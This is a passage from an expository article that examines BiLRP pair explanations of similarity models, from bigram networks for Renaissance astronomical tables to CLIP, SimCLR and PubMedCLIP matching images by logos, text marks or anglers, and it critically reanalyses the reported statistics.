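Eberle and colleagues conclude that BiLRP "can clearly establish" the bigram network's superiority for this task. They stress that a single pair of tables was enough, and they argue that checking similarity scores alone would have required much more data.

If the explanation of a single pair is faithful, it shows that borders can raise the similarity VGG-16 assigns to two tables. Someone looking only at similarity scores would have needed many of them to suspect this. One pair doesn't show how often borders matter or whether they change which tables come out as most similar.

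One successful example is weak support for a general favourable verdict on the bigram network. Most of the support comes from the network's design. The score depends only on the digit maps, and summing over the page guarantees matches between different positions, so BiLRP confirmed what the last two steps ensure for any input. The digit detector is the part that can fail, and the 2023 *Insightful analysis* measured this for a later version. On fully annotated pages, a detector trained only on digits had almost 60% of its activation outside the digits, on things like letters and geometric drawings. Adding patches without digits to the training data cut this to 9%. Both versions classified single digits with 95–96% accuracy, so the fault did not show in the accuracy, and it might not have shown in a pair of tables with little text either.

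The chosen tables were also known to match. A search for similar tables depends equally on low scores for tables that don't match, and an explanation of one true match gives no information about those scores.

A later test with labels did compare the models. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, used 71 pages of tables that give the Sun's position in the zodiac, which an expert had labelled. They split the pages in half at random ten times and assigned each test page the label of its nearest neighbour in the other half. The table gives the purity of the resulting groups, which is high when pages end up with others of their own kind:

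| What represents a page | Purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of detected bigrams | 90% |
| Summed bigram activations | 81% |
| Counts of single digits | 78% |
| VGG-16 activations | 64% |

This supports the earlier conclusion about VGG-16, with some reservations. The network with summed activations is closest to the 2020 version, and it leads VGG-16 by 17 points, not 26. It beats counting single digits by only 3 points, a difference too small to mean much with about 35 test pages per split. This test also used activations from VGG-16's last convolutional block, whereas the BiLRP comparison used layer 17, which did better on all three transfer tasks. All 71 pages show one kind of table, although the *Insightful analysis* describes it as a hard case because it contains only the numbers 1 to 31.

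### The whole corpus

The 2024 study covered 359 editions printed between 1472 and 1650, about 76,000 pages. Its improved digit detector was trained on about 2,500 annotated numbers and reached 96% accuracy. VGG-16 had compared tables badly, but a version trained to recognise table pages helped find them by proposing candidates, which people then checked, leaving 9,793 pages. On pages with complete annotations, the correlation between detected and true bigram counts ranged from 0.84 for pages with few digits to 0.93 for pages with many.

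The researchers then sorted the table pages into 1,500 clusters and measured how varied the printed tables were in each period and city. Variety fell sharply between 1540 and 1560, but the drop disappeared when they removed one group of tables from editions by Finé. Frankfurt's tables also varied little, because 13 of its 17 editions were reprints of two.

One case study followed tables of climate zones, the bands into which ancient geographers divided the habitable world. The old tables list seven zones, and newer ones list 24, reaching from the equator to the polar circle. The 24-zone table spread mainly in books that also printed the old one, so it did not simply replace it. The clusters also revealed a rarer version with nine zones, which extended the old scheme just far enough north to include Wittenberg.

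Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check the similarity scores. The historical findings come from the clusters and from historians reading the sources. They report that the scores are consistently based on the numbers on the page, while explanations for general pretrained models were much harder to interpret.

In another case study, a sound match between two versions of the zodiac tables misses a difference that matters to historians. One version is for the 16th century and the other for the time of the ancient poets. On 1 January, the Sun is 21 degrees into Capricorn in the first and 16 degrees in the second. Both versions contain practically the same numbers, but their columns are shifted against each other by a fixed number of days. The embedding ignores the position of each number, so the model treats the two versions as similar, while historians can see in the shift an effort to date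 events in ancient texts.

The study illustrates the shift with the matches for a single bigram, "30". The pairing adds little here. The embedding only totals each bigram over the page, so every "30" on one page matches every "30" on the other. The positions of the 30s on each page are enough to show the shift, and two heatmaps for that bigram would show it equally well.

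## What pair explanations found in CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins

Unlike VGG-16, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from pairs of matching inputs instead of class labels, and engineers reuse their embeddings for many tasks. Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to these three encoders and to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. They then checked how classifiers built on the embeddings performed when the suspicious features no longer helped.

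The team released the study as a preprint in August 2024. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures below come from the preprint and may differ from those in the journal.

### Encoders, classifiers and test sets

All four encoders use ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with weights released by their developers. The comparison model, labeled "supervised" in the tables, is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's class labels.

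For each task, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to explain the dot products of image pairs from the same class. They also trained a linear classifier, which computes a learned weighted sum of the embedding entries. They tested it on an ordinary test set and a harder one to see how much its accuracy depended on a particular feature or source of images.

| Task | Encoders | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
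| COVID-19 or not, from chest X-rays | PubMedCLIP | Only scans from the more varied of two collections |
| Eight classes of truck and van | CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins | The same photographs with a logo added to each |
| Sixteen classes of fish | CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins | Only photographs with people in them, reweighted by class |

### Written marks on chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment imitates the early months of the pandemic, when hospitals had few COVID-19 scans and researchers added older scans as negative examples. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected the older scans in a single hospital between 1992 and 2015. The COVID-19 scans came from a public GitHub collection that draws on many sources and also contains some negative scans. No patient appeared in both the training set and the test set.

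| Scans | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, COVID-positive | 272 | 70 |
| GitHub, COVID-negative | 168 | 25 |
| NIH, COVID-negative | 2,552 | 45 |

Every positive scan came from GitHub, and 94% of the negative training scans came from the NIH, so anything that reveals a scan's source also helps predict the diagnosis.

For two pairs of COVID-positive scans, BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to text-like annotations shared by both scans, rather than to the lungs. The supplement shows the same for more pairs from each collection. The annotations on the NIH scans were very similar, while those on the GitHub scans varied in type and position.

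Kauffmann and colleagues also drew a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional plot that usually places similar embeddings close together. The scans clustered more by source than by diagnosis, and GitHub's positive scans overlapped considerably with its negative ones. The map is informative only if someone already knows the sources and colours the points by them. BiLRP did not need the sources, although a person still had to recognise that the highlighted marks were irrelevant.

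The table shows the classifier's results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive scans and the accuracy on negative scans.

| Test scans | Balanced accuracy | Healthy scans classified as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 | 88.6% | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| NIH only | 100% (all negative) | 0 of 45 |

The fault is hard to see in the overall figure because the NIH scans are so easy to classify. A rule that calls every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1% on the full test set without using the lungs. On the GitHub scans alone, this rule would score 50%, so the classifier, which scored 75.2%, learned more than the source. The false-positive rate of 40% is imprecise because it comes from only 25 scans, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%.

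The supplement traces the fault from the similarity scores to the classifier. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, and its output can be written as a weighted sum of similarity scores:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(x_i) + \theta$$

Each training scan x_i raises or lowers the output in proportion to its similarity to the new scan. The weight α_i is positive for COVID-positive training scans and negative for the others, and θ is a constant. The model predicts COVID-19 when the output is above zero.

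Suppose an embedding has one entry for the lettering on GitHub scans and another for the NIH's mark. A positive training scan has the embedding (1, 0), a negative one has (0, 1), their weights are 1 and −1, and θ is zero. A healthy person's scan from GitHub also has the embedding (1, 0), so it gets an output of 1 and a diagnosis of COVID-19. A healthy person's scan from the NIH gets −1 and the correct diagnosis.

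LRP heatmaps for the real classifier are consistent with this. The evidence for COVID-19 came largely from annotations, and the evidence against it from marks in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the classifier often mistakes GitHub negatives for COVID-19 cases because they lack the marks on the NIH scans, which make up most of the negative class.

The preprint's tables don't include accuracy for scans with the marks erased or the lungs covered. The two collections also differ in patients and equipment, which could explain some of the false positives. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) summarises a related test by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays. This did not worsen COVID-19 classification by certain networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on COVID-19 data. The result suggests that such networks can classify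 these scans without the lungs, but it may not apply to PubMedCLIP, which is a different model.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, says in its article *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. This is plausible because PubMedCLIP is CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. The preprint gives no classification results for the original CLIP on the X-rays, so its evidence for inheritance is that CLIP also matches text in ordinary photographs.

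### Logos on garbage trucks

The truck task uses eight ImageNet classes: minivan, moving van, police van, fire engine, garbage truck, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck. Some of the garbage truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner. For two such photographs, BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score to the logos, but it attributed SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores to the trucks.

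To test the effect on classification, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs, 50 from each class, so the logo no longer distinguished garbage trucks from other vehicles.

| Encoder | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | −18 |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | −1 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 |
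| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | −2 |

The two test sets differ only in the logo, so the logo must have caused CLIP's loss of 18 correct answers. With the logo, 43 of CLIP's 78 mistakes (55.1%) were photographs of other vehicles labelled "garbage truck", which is the kind of error that BiLRP's drawing suggested. For the other encoders this share was below 15%, close to the 12.5% expected if the errors were spread evenly over the eight classes.

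The supplement's text gives different accuracies for the original photographs: 86.6% for CLIP, 85.7% for the supervised network, 82.9% for Barlow Twins and 77.7% for SimCLR. The table it refers to has the lower figures shown above, which match the table in the main paper. The text also describes CLIP as the worst performer on the photographs with logos, but in both tables it comes second, 0.3 points ahead of Barlow Twins. Both sets of accuracies give the same ranking on the original photographs.

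BiLRP also showed that the supervised network matched features of garbage trucks without separating the parts, so wheels in one photograph were linked to the roof in the other. Kauffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had specialised too much in telling classes apart. Two separate heatmaps could not have shown which parts were linked, although they might have revealed the match between the small logos.

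### People holding fish

ImageNet's photographs of fish often show anglers holding their catch. According to BiLRP, all three encoders based the similarity of such photographs on the people and largely ignored the fish, whereas the supervised network matched the fish. CLIP matched faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched bodies.

People are more common in some of the sixteen classes than in others, so a classifier can use them as a clue to the species. Kauffmann and colleagues used an existing object detector to find the test photographs with people in them. If a class had more than ten such photographs, they weighted those photographs to count as ten in total. For example, if 40 photographs of one species show people, each counts as a quarter of a photograph.

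| Encoder | Original | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The preprint emphasises the falls from the first column to the second, 7.5 points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR. The last column makes these harder to interpret, because it shows that every encoder's accuracy is lower than the original without people as well as with them. This could not happen with unweighted accuracies, because the accuracy on a whole test set always lies between the accuracies on its two parts. The likely reason is the reweighting, which gives more influence to classes with few photographs in the part being scored. Part of each fall therefore probably comes from the weighting and would occur even for an encoder that ignored people.

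The supervised network's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on the photographs with people, which gives a rough idea of how large that part is. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points more than that for Barlow Twins, 1.6 more for SimCLR and 0.7 more for CLIP. The reweighted set has an effective size of at most 160 photographs, so 1.6 points correspond to fewer than three of them. Barlow Twins was also the only encoder that did worse with people than without them.

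The pattern of errors is somewhat stronger evidence that SimCLR relies on people as a clue. People appear most often in six classes (barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray), so they are a misleading clue for any other fish. On the photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were fish wrongly assigned to one of these six classes, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Some of these species look alike, but that should raise the supervised network's share too.

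CLIP had the highest accuracy on the original fish photographs, and its accuracy fell less than SimCLR's on those with people, although BiLRP showed that it matched faces. Every embedding entry counts in a similarity score, but a linear classifier learns a weight for each entry and can give little weight to those that respond to faces. LRP heatmaps for the CLIP classifier still highlighted faces in the examples Kauffmann and colleagues show, so the classifier still used faces in those photographs.

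### Removing the feature maps that respond to text

A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each of which records where a particular pattern occurs in the image. Kauffmann and colleagues removed from an early layer of CLIP the maps that responded most strongly to text, then repeated the truck test.

| Feature maps removed | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
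| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing a single map recovered 13 of the 18 lost answers, and removing five recovered all of them. With twenty maps removed, the logo still had no effect, but accuracy was almost four points lower on both test sets, presumably because some of those maps also carry information about the vehicles.

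This experiment is stronger evidence than a drawing alone because it changes the encoder and measures the result. It shows that the logo affected CLIP's classification through a few text-responsive maps. The table has no row for removing the same number of randomly chosen maps, which would show how specific the effect is. The experiment also doesn't test BiLRP's individual lines, since the researchers chose the maps by their response to text and measured classification accuracy instead of similarity scores.

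The table also casts doubt on the supplement's claim that CLIP's high accuracy on the original photographs comes partly from detecting the logo. Without the five maps, CLIP no longer reacted to logos but still reached 85.2% on those photographs. It therefore did not need the logo to reach its original accuracy, although the logo did mislead it when placed on other vehicles.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder because one repair could benefit every classifier built on it, whereas classifiers would have to be repaired again for each new task. They tested this on one task, and the same maps could be essential for others, such as reading road signs. The preprint reports no comparable repair for the fish or the X-rays. Removing the features that respond to people would also be more drastic, since many tasks need them.

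### Why the encoders differ

CLIP matched truck photographs by their logos, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the same photographs by the trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that faults such as matching by logo come more from how the encoders learn than from the data.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two random crops of one photograph. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the encoder represent the fish as well. A logo in the corner often falls outside at least one of the crops, which may be why these two encoders did not use it. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces often help to identify the right caption.

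The comparison between SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network supports this explanation best, because all three learned from ImageNet and have the same network design. They differ in their training signal, and only the supervised network matched the fish. CLIP learned from a different, much larger image collection, so its preference for text could come from the collection, the captions or both. Retraining SimCLR with other crops would test the cropping explanation directly, but the preprint reports no such experiment.

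The study also found a related fault in detectors of manufacturing defects. Some relied on fine image noise and missed many more defects once a smoother resizing method removed that noise.

### Replications and newer encoders

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these BiLRP experiments. Nobody appears to have published a pair explanation of two images for DINOv2 or DINOv3 (Meta's self-supervised vision transformers), SigLIP-2, or encoders of pathology microscope images either. The findings about image-to-image similarity therefore come from encoders with a ResNet-50 design, the most recent of which date from the early 2020s.

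Pair explanations of newer encoders compare an image with a caption instead. For example, Baniecki and colleagues draw the strongest interactions for the same photographs and captions in CLIP and SigLIP-2. This comparison needs some care because the cells of the two models' pair matrices don't correspond exactly. The CLIP version takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and the SigLIP-2 version takes 256 × 256, so patches of 32 pixels give 49 patches in one and 64 in the other. The two models also split captions into different tokens.

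BiLRP could be applied to vision transformers, since Vasileiou and Eberle have already applied it to text transformers. However, many image encoders add steps such as merging neighbouring patches or restricting attention to small windows, and LRP needs a suitable rule for each. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) reduce these steps to four basic kinds of operation with one rule each in *HiLRP*. They found that simpler extensions of LRP could lose all relevance deep in the network or inflate it several times over, even when the heatmaps still highlighted the right object. A BiLRP drawing built from such heatmaps could look equally convincing, so checking the sum of its shares is particularly important for these encoders.

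HiLRP also explains similarities without class labels. Nishankar and colleagues compute the cosine between a self-supervised encoder's embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image. They then pass this score back to the photograph's pixels, holding the lengths of the embeddings constant, as is usual for a cosine. The resulting heatmap covers only the photograph, so it doesn't show which parts of the photograph the encoder paired with which parts of the mirror image.

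In pathology, researchers have used a different method to find a problem similar to the one in the X-ray study. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible traces in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available encoders and found that all strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from their embeddings than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these embeddings confused two types of cancer, the errors were caused specifically by images of the other type from the same centre.

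*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) describes an experiment on how much such traces affect whole-slide classifiers. The experiment varies the link between medical centre and diagnosis in the training data, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For example, V is 0.6 if half of all slides are cancerous and centre A supplies 80% of the cancerous slides and 20% of the others, with centre B supplying the rest. In the X-ray study's training set, V between collection and diagnosis was about 0.76. Varying V shows how much a classifier's performance drops as the misleading link grows stronger, which a single test on one mixed collection cannot show.

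A pair explanation could show which parts of two slides support their similarity, but it might not settle whether the medical centre is responsible. Staining colours the whole slide, including the cells a pathologist would examine, so it has no distinct location for BiLRP to show, unlike a logo in a corner. If an encoder matches two slides by their shade of purple, BiLRP's lines may still connect cells with cells, just as they would if the encoder matched the shapes of the cells. Recolouring one slide and measuring the similarity again would distinguish a match in colour from a match in shape.

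## When a similarity rests on the wrong features

Kauffmann and colleagues describe encoders that match trucks by a logo, or fish by the angler holding them, as "right for the wrong reasons". The phrase is clear for a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. An encoder only returns vectors, so the phrase needs a definition before anyone can judge whether a BiLRP visualization supports it.

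### What counts as a Clever Hans match

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) defines the effect for classifiers. A classifier shows the Clever Hans effect if its output depends on a feature, such as a source tag, that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. As a result, the classifier performs worse on data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

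For an encoder, a task has to take the place of the label. The task specifies which inputs belong together, for example photographs of the same type of truck. Two inputs form a Clever Hans match if they meet three conditions:

- They belong together.
- Their similarity score is high, meaning clearly above the usual score of inputs that don't belong together.
- The score would fall to that usual level if someone removed from both inputs a feature that has no bearing on whether they belong together.

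Suppose that photographs of different types of truck usually score 0.4 and that two photographs of garbage trucks score 0.9. If erasing a logo from both lowers their score to 0.4, the pair is a Clever Hans match. If the score falls only to 0.8, the logo contributes to the match, but other features account for most of it. If a garbage truck and a pickup score 0.9 because they share a logo, the encoder has made an ordinary mistake, which an accuracy test would count. The test would miss a Clever Hans match because the two photographs do belong together.

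If the explanation is faithful, a large share for the two logos in a pair matrix is evidence that the similarity score would fall without them. To judge the encoder on that basis, we must also assume that the logo is irrelevant, that the pairs shown are typical, and that the similarity scores predict what systems built on the embeddings will do. Kauffmann and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that unsupervised training tends to produce such matches, which further assumes that the training objective caused the match and the data did not.

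### Irrelevant to which task?

Whether a feature is a wrong reason to match two photographs depends on the task. A shared logo is a good reason if the aim is to find the right caption, since captions often name companies, but a bad one if the aim is to identify the type of truck. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so an encoder that uses logos is doing what its training rewarded.

Kauffmann and colleagues write that their BiLRP analysis of the X-rays did not focus on a specific downstream task with its labels. This is true of the computation, which uses only the encoder and two images. But their choice of pairs did depend on the task. Both scans in each pair were COVID-positive, and they call the similarity "right" because the scans share that label.

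Naming the task answers most of the objection. A match that is "wrong for telling trucks apart" can be fine for another purpose. How much this narrows the verdict depends on the encoder. PubMedCLIP is for medical images, and lettering is irrelevant to almost any diagnosis, so the case for calling a match on lettering wrong is strong. The case is weaker when a general-purpose encoder matches fish photographs by the people in them, because many users want to find pictures of people.

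Kauffmann and colleagues concede that features of people can be useful, but they object that the encoders respond to people and suppress the fish. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines suppression without mentioning a task. An encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value that feature takes. For example, an encoder that encodes only colour gives red cubes and red spheres the same embeddings, so no classifier can recover the shape from them.

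This definition still requires judgment, because every useful encoder should suppress something, such as camera noise. A BiLRP drawing also cannot establish that an encoder suppresses a feature in this sense. A drawing without lines between the fish means the fish added little to that score, but the embeddings may still record the species in small values. Classifiers trained on these embeddings identified most of the sixteen kinds of fish correctly even in photographs without people. Unless the backgrounds alone were enough to identify the species, the encoders had not suppressed the fish in Robinson's sense.

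### A few pairs out of thousands

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. The 272 COVID-positive training scans in the X-ray study form 36,856 pairs, and all 2,992 training scans form about 4.5 million. In the paper and its supplement, the researchers show a handful of pairs that they selected as examples for each encoder. Even if they had drawn two pairs at random and found the fault in both, the 95% confidence interval for how often it occurs would run from about 16% to 100%.

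One remedy is to draw the pairs at random and report how often the fault appears. If it appears in 30 of 100 random pairs, the confidence interval narrows to about 21–40%. This requires a criterion for the fault, for instance that at least half of the score comes from pairs of patches within the logos.

BiLRP's factored form also allows a summary of all pairs at once. Let L_m(a) be the LRP map of image a for embedding entry m. The average pair matrix over all N² combinations of N images, including each image with itself, is

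$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{a,b}\sum_m L_m(a) \otimes L_m(b) = \sum_m \bar L_m \otimes \bar L_m$$

where L̄_m is the average of the N maps for entry m. Nobody has to compute a single pair matrix to get this average. It works well for an artifact that always sits in the same place, such as a logo in the lower left corner. Wheels and faces appear in different places, so their matches blur across the average.

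For objects that move around, a user can add up each LRP map inside the object's outline. This gives one number s_m(a) per embedding entry, and the share of the score that comes from the object in image a paired with the object in image b is

$$\sum_m s_m(a)\, s_m(b)$$

All these shares come from one matrix multiplication. For 400 photographs and an encoder with 1,000 embedding entries, computing the maps takes 400,000 LRP passes, while explaining each of the 79,800 pairs separately would take about 160 million. The object detector that found the people in the fish photographs could supply their outlines. But this summary only measures the contribution of a feature that somebody already suspects.

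Clustering explanations automatically can reveal a suspicious feature that nobody had identified beforehand, as it did with the plain borders of aeroplane photographs. Pathak and colleagues place BiLRP and the clustering of relevance maps in the same family of diagnostic methods. They write that these methods need no labels, but lack validation, produce many false positives, scale poorly and do not prove causation.

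Summaries of many pairs are practical when the features have names. In their study of sentence encoders, Vasileiou and Eberle could total the shares of 1,379 sentence pairs by part of speech because every word has one, whereas image patches have no such labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues' drawings suggested what to test, but their test with the pasted logos is a better reply because it does not depend on which pairs they drew. CLIP's accuracy fell modestly in that test, which confirms the fault and also shows that most of its correct answers did not rest on the logo.

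### From similarity scores to a classifier

The classifier in the X-ray study, a linear support vector machine (SVM), outputs a weighted sum of similarity scores plus a constant. Its output is f(x) = w · φ(x) + θ, and it is trained to separate the classes while keeping the weight vector w as short as possible. Any w is the sum of a linear combination of the training embeddings and a part at right angles to all of them. The right-angle part lengthens w without changing any training output, so the best w doesn't have one. Therefore w = Σ α_i φ(x_i) for some numbers α_i, and f(x) = Σ α_i φ(x_i) · φ(x) + θ, where each φ(x_i) · φ(x) is the similarity score between x and a training example.

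The same argument applies to other linear classifiers whose training penalises long weight vectors, and BiLRP can explain each similarity score in the sum. Some α_i are positive and others negative, so large contributions can cancel, and a feature that dominates the scores may not dominate the classifier.

Suppose an encoder has two embedding entries. The first is 10 if a photograph contains a person and 0 if not. The second is 1 for a tench and −1 for a coho. Two photographs of anglers with tench both have the embedding (10, 1), so their dot product is 101. A pair explanation attributes 100 of the 101, or 99%, to the people.

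Now train an SVM on two photographs. If both show anglers, the embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the best weights are (0, 1). The classifier ignores people completely. In terms of similarity, a new tench with an angler scores 101 with the training tench and 99 with the training coho, and 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 99 = 1. If only the tench has an angler, the embeddings are (10, 1) and (0, −1), and the best weights are about (0.19, 0.04), with θ ≈ −0.96. The table gives both classifiers' outputs, where a positive number means "tench":

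| New photograph | Embedding | Anglers with both species in training | Anglers only with tench in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench with angler | (10, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tench alone | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.92 (wrong) |
| Coho with angler | (10, −1) | −1 | 0.92 (wrong) |
| Coho alone | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

Both classifiers use the same encoder, with the same BiLRP drawing. They differ only in the mix of photographs they were trained on, which determines whether matching images by the people in them does any harm.

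In the harmful case, either entry alone would separate the two training photographs. The SVM relies on the person entry because its values are large, so a small weight is enough, and SVM training favors short weight vectors. A fish signal that is present but weak is therefore still dangerous. Kauffmann and colleagues also say that suppressed fish features expose classifiers to even mild misleading correlations.

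An image search engine returns the image with the highest similarity score, so the scores directly determine its output and no feature's contribution cancels. Suppose a user searches with a photograph of a tench with an angler, represented as (10, 1), and the database holds a coho with an angler, (10, −1), and a tench alone, (0, 1). The scores are 99 and 1, so the engine returns the coho instead of the tench. A pair explanation is therefore stronger evidence about search and nearest-neighbour methods than about trained classifiers.

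### Scores that depend on an arbitrary scale

The sizes of the embedding entries, which determine the shares, may also not reflect anything the model learned. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings. If two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 leaves all predictions the same, but the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the item entries and multiplying the user entries instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

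A pair explanation of either cosine could be perfectly faithful even though training did not determine the cosine's value. In one special case, Steck and colleagues find a scale at which the cosine between any two different items is zero. On simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items, three moderate choices of scale gave very different cosines for the same model.

The result covers only linear models whose training penalises the size of the predictions. When training penalises the user and item embeddings separately, the scale is fixed and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they don't prove it.

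Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to rescale the entries disappears if training scales every embedding to length one, as it does for CLIP and SimCLR, because rescaling would then give some embeddings the wrong length. Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains for models that normalise only after training.

The proof overlooks the case where rescaling the embedding entries changes a cosine but keeps every embedding at length one. For example, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) have length one and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first entries by 1.225 and their second entries by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length one but have a cosine of 0.5. This is unlikely when there are many more inputs than embedding entries, so the reply holds in practice.

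It doesn't settle the matter for SimCLR, however. SimCLR normalises the output of its projection head, but researchers discard the head and use the layer before it. If an entry of that layer becomes ten times smaller and the head's weights for it become ten times larger, the head's output and the contrastive loss stay the same. If the fish encoder above were such a layer, shrinking its person entry from 10 to 1 would lower the people's share of the score from 99% to 50%. If training penalises large weights, the penalty will favour some scales over others, but not on the basis of how much the fish should count towards the score.

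In practice, users get whatever scale training ended with. That scale affects both a search engine and an SVM, so the explanation accurately describes the encoder as it stands. But a drawing dominated by people is much weaker evidence about what the encoder failed to learn.

### The training objective or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the faults of SimCLR and Barlow Twins to random cropping, and those of CLIP to caption matching. Cropping could have this effect because it removes some features more often than others. If a random crop includes a corner logo 30% of the time and a person in the middle 80% of the time, two independent crops will both include the logo in 9% of cases and the person in 64%, so the logo helps match the crops much less often than the person does.

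Controlled experiments support the general idea. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) placed two handwritten digits on each image, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. They trained some networks with SimCLR and others with class labels, using the same network design and cropping for both. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the fixed-size digit from the embeddings.

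| Training | Both digits 20 pixels | Second digit 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 39.9% |
| No training | 16.5% | 16.5% |

When the second digit was large, the small digit could be classified hardly more accurately from the features of SimCLR trained at the higher temperature than from those of an untrained network. The classifier was given only one digit at a time, so the large digit must have affected the result through the encoder's training.

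In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li printed copies of a digit over ImageNet photographs. The more distinct digits they used, the better SimCLR's embeddings identified digits and the worse they identified the objects in the photographs. Training with class labels was almost unaffected. They also gave images extra channels containing a random number that was the same in both views. A few bits were enough to keep contrastive training from learning anything useful about the image, while a generative model of similar size was much less affected.

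Robinson and colleagues explain why better optimisation does not fix this. Suppose each image has a colour and a shape, both spread evenly over their possible values, and that altering the image changes neither. An encoder that returns only the colour, or only the shape, gives two views of one image identical embeddings and spreads different images evenly. With an unlimited number of comparison images, either encoder reaches the lowest possible loss. Robinson and colleagues prove more generally that some encoders with the lowest loss suppress a given feature and others keep it.

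They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing more similar comparison images, improved shape and texture but worsened colour. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) reports a theoretical result that contrastive training has many local minima that discard much of the information in the input. It proposes adding a prediction task that forces the encoder to retain that information.

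These studies show that the objective matters when the data are the same, but not that the data matter less. In the table, enlarging the second digit lowers the score of the network trained on labels by 0.1 points, and switching from labels to SimCLR lowers it by 0.4 points if the digits are equally large. Doing both lowers it by 78.8 points. Almost all of the drop requires both an easy competing feature in the data and an objective that the network can meet using that feature, so it makes little sense to attribute separate shares of the drop to the data and the objective.

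The result also depends on how the contrastive objective is set up, since changing the temperature alone moved the accuracy from 20.3% to 39.9%. Chen, Luo and Li point out that most of the test images were artificial. They worked mainly with methods that compare different images, which Barlow Twins does not do. However, they saw the same suppression in a preliminary test of BYOL, which also doesn't compare different images.

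The comparison of CLIP with SimCLR is much less controlled, because the two also learned from different image collections. Training both on the same captioned photographs would be a fairer test. Kauffmann and colleagues also mention earlier work that found that supervised classifiers relied on logos for the same garbage truck class. Supervised training can evidently produce this fault too, although their own supervised network did not have it.

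*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) treats suppression as a problem for both image-only and image–text training. It reviews several proposed causes, including random alterations that destroy a feature before the encoder can learn it. Besides favouring large objects, cropping could make small ones harder to learn in this way.

Kauffmann and colleagues make a more controlled comparison outside similarity models. Their detectors of manufacturing defects all used the same images, and changing only the formula for distance between images more than doubled the loss of performance after a change in image resizing. Yet blurring the images, which removes the misleading noise, restored nearly all of the lost performance. Here too, changing either the method or the data helped.

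### What a pair explanation adds

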